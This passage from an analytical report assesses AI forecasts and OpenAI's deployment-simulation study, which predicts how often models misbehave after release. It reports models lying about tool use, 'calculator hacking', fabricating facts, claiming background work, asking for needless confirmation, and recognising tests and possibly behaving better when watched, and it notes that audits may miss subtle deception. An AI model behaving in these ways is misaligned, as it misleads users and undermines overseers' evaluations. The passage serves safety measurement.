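| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because it combined two groups whose errors were in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2 to 24 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 per cent above it among those who answered later.

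On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. This gives a skill score of about 0.67. A continued trend would be a fairer baseline for record scores, but Epoch AI does not report that comparison. FrontierMath was too new to have a usable trend, since a straight line through its first two records would have reached 100 per cent within about four months. Epoch AI suspects that respondents did badly on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate.

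Revenue allows a rough comparison. Many respondents said they expected it to double or triple. Tripling the starting value would have given $14 billion, slightly worse than the median forecast. But that value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Tripling the newer figure gives $19 billion, which is better than the median forecast but still far too low. A forecast of no change in public concern would have missed by only about 0.2 points.

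The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent for each. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

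Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. The share of ranges that contained the outcome varied from 58 per cent for revenue to 87 per cent for SWE-bench Verified. More than 100 people gave a range for each question, but the survey had only ten outcomes, and scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

### How fast is the world moving relative to AI 2027?

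*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then surpassing people at almost everything during 2027. In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its quantitative predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026)).

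To get this figure, they estimated a pace for each of 15 predictions. If the scenario has a quantity reaching some level in six months and it takes twelve, the pace is 50 per cent. They then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across them, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives higher figures, a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted.

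The authors prefer the lower figures because they consider computing power less informative about AI progress than direct measures of what AI can do. That is reasonable, but the choice affects the scenario's dates, which they also adjust using the pace. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, in December 2027. At 84 per cent they would happen in May 2027, and at 58 per cent in April 2028. A forecaster who plans to use such a figure should therefore decide how to group the predictions before seeing the results.

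The predictions behind the average also varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 per cent. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the scenario. The authors did not compare their other predictions with a simple reference forecast, so we cannot tell from their grading whether the scenario was more accurate than a continuation of past trends.

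The lowest pace, 17 per cent, was for "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic argued that uplift matters most and that the 65 per cent mainly reflects other things, such as benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed. To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, while it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Both increases are 0.3, but the real figure ended only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point, so the measured pace is 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17 per cent. The authors lowered their estimate of the starting point after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so this grade compares one estimate with another.

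The grade for progress on METR's 80 per cent time horizon depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 104 per cent of the pace in a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but 66 per cent of the pace in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Anyone scoring the published forecast should use that graph, including its error. The model's trajectory is a better guide to whether its assumptions were sound.

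Later in 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in what they counted.

A low pace also doesn't mean that the forecasters' expectations were wrong by the same amount. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. But a scenario describes one path in detail and gives no probabilities, so it can't be scored with a proper scoring rule.

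Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes much to a scenario he wrote in 2021, and a colleague did some of the grading of that forecast too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another author of *AI 2027*, claims that he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. He had predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

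### Ajeya Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra of METR came third in the 2025 survey. By her own account, she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low.

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, and she gave a 60 per cent chance that the figure would fall between 15 and about 40 hours. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess for December to over 100 hours (Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

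The new measurement alone was weak evidence for such a large change. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.3 hours or so that horizons would have reached if they had kept doubling every 196 days since Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's other reasons were that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once and that AI agents had built programs that would take a person weeks. Her revision may well prove right, but it does not yet show that her earlier forecast was wrong. It also changed the target from the longest horizon METR reports to the one METR would find if it had hard enough tasks, so nobody may ever be able to score the revised forecast.

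In August she graded ten other predictions from January, with help from two AI models. She had estimated about an 80 per cent chance that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judges that AI is reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted.

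That is hard to derive from the individual verdicts. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach, and she counted it as achieved "in spirit". Her January probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December. With 60 per cent of the period gone, three successes would be on pace and four a little ahead, and the choice between those counts depends on one ambiguous verdict. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

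### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the questions and scores the answers, while other people make the forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

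Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the date of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 25 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 10 per cent. For the gold medal alone, which AI systems earned in July 2025, experts had given 9 per cent and superforecasters 2 per cent.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than forecasts that assumed either no change or a continued trend. The median of their forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. Many of these questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't mean that a no-change forecast would have worked for AI benchmarks.

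The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts regularly. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent by the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

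A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' forecast amounted to about two. The forecast was still too low, but a miss of three problems is much less impressive than a five-year error. Luck also tends to raise the best score when there are so few problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's longest 80 per cent time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). So 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that the experts expected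 by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups also did so at first in an earlier exercise by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023. In the second year, machine learning researchers became better calibrated, while superforecasters' forecasts remained too low. General caution about technology does not explain these underestimates well, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

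People who expected rapid progress have made errors in both directions. In the 2025 survey, five of the seven numerical medians were too low and two were too high. If each direction were equally likely and the outcomes were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen 45 per cent of the time. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, and she now thinks she was too low for 2026.

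These records also contain fewer separate outcomes than they seem to. The survey, *AI 2027* and Cotra's 2025 forecasts all cover SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's revenue, and Cotra was answering the survey's questions. The people involved also overlap. Lifland, who helped write and grade *AI 2027*, co-founded AI Digest, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's announcement of the scenario. AI Digest designed the survey partly to track the view of AI that the scenario presents.

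One unexpected development can also make many forecasts wrong together. Reasoning models probably lifted scores in programming, mathematics and computer use at about the same time, so several forecasts that were too low may reflect a single failure to foresee these models. People also mostly write questions about new benchmarks on which AI still does badly, so scores have far more room to come in above forecasts than below them. Experts' low forecasts go back to 2021 and cover several kinds of test, so shared causes may not explain all of them. But there are too few independent surprises to estimate a reliable correction for the next forecast.

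Accuracy over a few years does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

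## How well can a model's behaviour after release be predicted before it?

A forecast of one model's behaviour is easier to check than a forecast of AI progress, because the developer can start counting the model's mistakes as soon as people use it. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts in the OpenAI study discussed earlier, using a method called deployment simulation. They replayed users' conversations with the previous model, had the unreleased model write the replies, and counted how often it misbehaved.

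### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually test new models with prompts that they wrote or selected to be difficult. The results show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it will misbehave in normal use. Models can also recognise many of these tests, and may behave better when they do. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 99 to 100 per cent of transcripts from ordinary tests, 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

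To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team drew a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, hate and help with violent crime, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to work on a task in the background. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of replies that contained it. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking checked real replies in the same way.

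Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison consistent, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all invented facts, the forecast and the outcome may match exactly while both are half the true rate. The forecasts also leave out business customers, conversations with file attachments, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

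### The score and the three hypotheses

If the grader finds K cases in N real replies, a forecast rate of p gets a score of

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N,

where lower is better. This is the logarithmic score applied to counts, and it is proper. It also gives common misbehaviour far more weight than rare misbehaviour. The simulation predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when there were 322, and 1.3 cases of extremist content when there were 4.6. The extremism forecast was further off as a ratio, but the error on fabricated facts cost about 40 times as much. Williams and colleagues say they care mainly about ratios, and chose this score because it suits statistical tests.

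They registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation predicts rates better than assuming that each rate stays where it was for the previous model.
- It also predicts them better than estimates from "challenging prompts", an existing OpenAI test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

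### Right in 12 of 13 cases, or 20 of 27?

The best-known result is about predicting whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, which is simpler than predicting its rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation had predicted trends correctly 92 per cent of the time. It was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for challenging prompts. But the 13 include only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody can know before a release which cases those will be.

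The full comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, or 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 cases and challenging prompts did so in 16. Among the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and challenging prompts in 9. Only one method was right in eight of the 27 cases, and in six of those it was the simulation. Eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 29 per cent of the time.

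Two further details weaken the headline result. Nine of the 13 cases come from retrospective studies of earlier releases, although a forum post by Williams and colleagues presents the 92 per cent as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four cases with large changes. Three of the six errors by challenging prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts. The prompts therefore gave no prediction, which the team counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

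If a predicted rise counts as an alarm, the 27 cases give this table:

| | Rate rose | Rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted a rise | 9 (hits) | 2 (false alarms) |
| Simulation predicted a fall | 5 (misses) | 11 (correct negatives) |

The simulation's hit rate was 64 per cent and its false alarm ratio was 18 per cent. Challenging prompts also caught nine of the 14 rises, but gave five false alarms, compared with the simulation's two. Both methods missed five rises, and missed rises are the errors that matter most for safety. For example, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

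Grouping cases by the forecast, the remedy for the forecaster's dilemma, is a fairer way to single out large changes. Based on the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. It predicted a rise in six of the 12, and all six rises happened. Unlike the 12 of 13, this record is directly useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, though six successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. The record also fits how OpenAI used the estimates at the time. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes them as primarily a check for worrying deteriorations.

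The directional test also lacks a simple reference forecast, since "no change" doesn't predict a direction. One candidate is a rule that whatever rose with the last release will fall with the next, and vice versa. On the two later releases, this rule gets 7 of 8 large changes right, as many as the simulation, and 11 of all 18 cases, compared with the simulation's 13. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the outcomes, so this is no evidence that it would keep working, but a future study could preregister the rule and test it.

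### Why did a strong correlation not mean skill?

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

The two results are compatible because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who knows only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get a high correlation. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". This is again the error of pooling unlike cases. The median error for GPT-5.4 was also about the same for both methods, at roughly a factor of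 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

A more demanding check is the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2, which is about 0.4, or about 0.7 without the worst forecast. Both changes start from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so chance errors in that rate inflate these correlations somewhat. Still, the simulation seems to provide some information about what would change. The table shows where it helped and where it failed.

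| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 ("no change") | Simulation | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation underestimated it 21-fold. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

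To trace the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between those replies and its real behaviour must come from the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. This gap explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed it. This explanation is plausible, but only new forecasts with the repaired system can confirm it.

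The harassment forecasts show how the simulation can be useful for predicting directions and still predict rates less accurately than "no change". For each of the three releases, the simulated rate was between 52 and 58 per cent of the real one. Such a constant error hardly affects the predicted direction, which comes from comparing one simulation with another, but it makes the predicted rate much too low. A forecaster could correct for this by multiplying the previous model's real rate by the simulated change. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives 54, much closer to the actual 63 than the simulation's 37. Over the nine kinds of harmful content that have published figures, it would have reduced the average error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39, compared with 1.63 for "no change" (geometric means). This correction was also chosen after looking at the outcomes, so it needs a test on a new release.

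Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This split is less informative than it looks, because a forecast of "no change" is most wrong for the rates that changed most.

Using older data may have made both the simulation and the "no change" forecast less accurate. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the period in which the team measured GPT-5.4, and rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next.

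### From the March forecasts to the final figures

The first section compared the simulation with challenging prompts at each stage of the study. The table repeats those results and adds the comparison with "no change". For each comparison, it gives the p-value and then the number of kinds of misbehaviour that the simulation predicted better.

| Stage | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
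|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (7 of 9) |
| April forecasts, outcomes not inspected | 0.20 (12 of 20) | 0.006 (8 of 9) |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 (11 of 20) | 0.047 (6 of 9) |

To get these p-values, the team calculated the simulation's advantage for each kind of misbehaviour, then went through every combination of keeping or reversing the signs of those advantages. The p-value is the share of combinations with an average advantage at least as large as the real one. Nine kinds give 512 combinations, so 0.006 means 3 of 512 and 0.047 means 24 of 512. The test treats the kinds as independent, although one change in training could easily affect several at once.

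The April revision changed the forecasts but not the categories, hypotheses, score or tests. It did not improve every forecast. The system card's estimate for harassment, made at release, works out to about 47 per 100,000, which is closer to the actual 63 than the April forecast of 37.

Besides the mistake in the estimates from challenging prompts, the team found a copying error: they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. GPT-5.4's rate was 322, so the error made "no change" look far worse than it was. By the scoring formula, correcting this number accounts for the whole shift between the April and final comparisons with "no change". A result that depends on one category out of 20 is fragile whichever method it favours, and leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

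Both corrections made the team's method look worse, and the team published the results from all three stages. Few developers give outsiders this much material to criticise a safety claim. The announcement is less careful, because it calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning that the team revised them more than six weeks after the release.

The team registered the first forecasts on 6 March, which it describes as before the release. But the system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy. The forecasts were prospective either way, because the period they covered had not begun.

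The confirmatory evidence that remains after the corrections is modest. The only significant advantage found before the team saw the outcomes was the April one over challenging prompts, and it relied on a faulty reference. The simulation's forecast errors for GPT-5.4 are still an outcome-blinded result, since neither mistake affected its forecasts. The corrections also left the hypothesis about new misbehaviour unchanged.

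### How rare a new misbehaviour could the audit detect?

After the release, an automated audit searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misaligned behaviour that were not on the list, and found none. The team had calculated in advance what such a result would rule out, assuming that the audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A kind with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance that the audit would miss one this common is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent.

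If one case were enough for detection and only one new kind of behaviour had to be considered, the 3/n rule from earlier would give a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000. Requiring ten cases and allowing for ten kinds raises the limit almost sevenfold, which is sensible because an audit can easily overlook a single strange reply.

The assumption that the audit never misses a kind with ten cases is harder to accept. If the audit detected only half the cases and still needed to detect ten, the limit would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The only evidence for its sensitivity comes from a simulated release of GPT-5.1, where it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the team already knew about it. Subtle deception would be harder to find, especially if a future model's written reasoning no longer reveals it.

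The limit of 3 in 100,000 also applies only to the audit after release. By the same rule, an audit of 200,000 simulated replies could rule out only new kinds with a rate above 10 per 100,000. The announcement gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate at which any behaviour can be measured. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain no cases 37 per cent of the time. Even a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean about 30,000 cases a day for a model that writes a billion replies a day.

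### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only OpenAI has its users' recent conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both worked on the main study, tried the method with public data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replays with the rates in real use.

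The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the prediction was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such predictions can separate common problems from rare ones, but a fixed list of typical rates might do the same. Rankings of the models are better evidence, because they don't depend on some kinds of misbehaviour being more common than others. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4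 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

The WildChat predictions were worst for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The conversations date from a time when few people used chatbots for long tasks, and about two thirds of them contain at most two user messages. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

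Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs, even though Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios. But agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts real behaviour, and the other developers' real rates are private. As Sheahan and Carroll note, models that make fewer ordinary mistakes may simply score better on both tests.

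### Simulating agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent edits files and sends requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

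The study forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour as an agent but does not score those forecasts against what GPT-5.5 later did, so the realism of its simulations does not show that the forecasts were accurate. OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures remain untested predictions until someone compares them with the rates after release.

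### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. A language model's replies vary at random, so even a prompt that nearly always gets a harmless reply has some small probability of getting a harmful one. The researchers measured this probability for each prompt and studied how the highest value rises with the number of prompts.

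If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 in n prompts reaches, their method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. To take invented numbers, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful reply, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful reply could still expect one soon after release.

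Small probabilities also add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models. One set of tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

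Their reference forecast fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. A simpler reference forecast would assume that the worst prompt after release will be no worse than the worst one in the test. Comparing the method with this forecast would show how much the extrapolation adds.

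In these experiments, the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts came from the same source. Real users change what they ask as models improve, and people who want harmful information adapt their prompts to whatever works. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when prompts change in these ways. Their largest simulated deployments were also far smaller than real ones, which involve billions of prompts.

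Developers can also search for realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that they can study it before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce such examples in the proportions in which they would really occur. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples replies until enough show the behaviour and then trains the model on those. That baseline needs some real examples to start from, and finding them may take too many samples for the rarest failures.

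## Should AI forecasts be held to the standards of other fields?

The evidence in the last three sections is thin by the standards of climate science or earthquake research. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the forecasts or a sign that those standards don't suit AI forecasting.

### Three positions

The strictest position is that AI forecasts should meet the same standards as forecasts in other fields. The rules against leakage, weak references and small samples follow from how evidence works, so they apply to forecasts of AI as much as to forecasts of rain. AI forecasts also influence investment and government policy, so errors can be expensive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, comes close to this view, arguing that influential models of AI progress deserve adversarial scrutiny comparable to that in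 climate modelling and macroeconomics, from institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

A more moderate position is to keep other fields' principles but adapt their tests, because AI forecasters have short records and their benchmarks change. Costa (2026) takes roughly this view in a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. He wants forecasters to set their backtest procedure in advance and to use proper scoring rules or check how often their intervals contain the outcome. But he doesn't think they have to wait for perfect measurements, as long as they show where extrapolation begins.

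Others hold that long-range AI scenarios are not forecasts and should not be scored as such, a case the RAND report also makes. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the report argues that governments should use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same way. By AGI it means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A scenario is useful to planners if it exposes a gap in their plans, even if it never happens. Scoring scenarios by whether they came true would favour unsurprising ones. Risbey and colleagues add a technical argument from climate science that skill is a property of a system that makes repeated forecasts, so it isn't strictly meaningful to call a single forecast skilful.

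RAND can consistently hold both views, because a planner can prepare for a scenario while a reviewer checks the model that produced its dates. But a scenario should lose its exemption from scoring once someone uses it as evidence of what will happen. Some people trust Daniel Kokotajlo's later forecasts because much of his 2021 scenario came true, but judging his record that way requires counting the misses too.

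### A past that may not resemble the future

The usual reason for treating AI differently is that its past may be a poor guide to its future. Developers could run out of money or data, or AI could start to speed up its own development. A forecasting method that worked from 2019 to 2025 might then fail.

Climate science and finance have the same problem (see the first section), but both fields still test. Risbey and colleagues say that assessments of climate predictions are inherently partial, because so few trials are possible, but are also the only direct measure of how those predictions perform. They would combine these assessments with other evidence, such as whether a model rests on sound theory and reproduces the important processes.

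The objection also weakens a trend forecast at least as much as its backtest. A trend line comes from past data, so if the past is no guide to the future, the forecaster has no reason to extend the line.

Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development has a better excuse for lacking evidence from backtests. That theory may predict nothing unusual about the years before the acceleration starts, and a backtest could then neither support nor refute it. In that case, its supporters should say that it is untested. They can also look for early signs of acceleration. According to the RAND report, the most relevant indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the report recommends that AI companies measure this in a standard way.

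A possible change in conditions limits what a good backtest can show. Suppose a method had an average error of 5 points in a backtest, compared with 10 for the reference forecast, for a skill of 0.5. A forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that conditions will change enough to make both wrong by 20 points. The method's expected error is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5, compared with 13 for the reference, and its expected skill falls to 0.27. If the method would be wrong by 30 points under the new conditions and the reference still by 20, the method's expected skill is only 0.04.

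The 30 per cent is a judgement that no backtest can supply. It is explicit and quantitative, as Ferro and colleagues recommend for such judgements in climate prediction, so readers who disagree can substitute their own number. The backtest still has to meet the same standards, because a leak or a weak reference would make the 0.5 wrong before anyone discounts it.

### When the yardstick changes

A more unusual problem in AI forecasting is that a forecast can outlast the benchmark it refers to, because benchmarks quickly become too easy. The tester then has to work out what a score on the old version would be on the new one.

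Revising a benchmark can substantially change the trend it measures. In January 2026 METR replaced the 170 tasks it used to estimate AI models' time horizons with a revised suite of 228. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new suite an improvement but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

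Costa compared the two suites using seven models that METR had measured on both. He fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

If b is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. Costa estimated b at 1.206 (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390), which would make one doubling on the old suite correspond to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted a fourfold rise on the old suite would then see a rise of about 5.3-fold on the new suite and appear too cautious.

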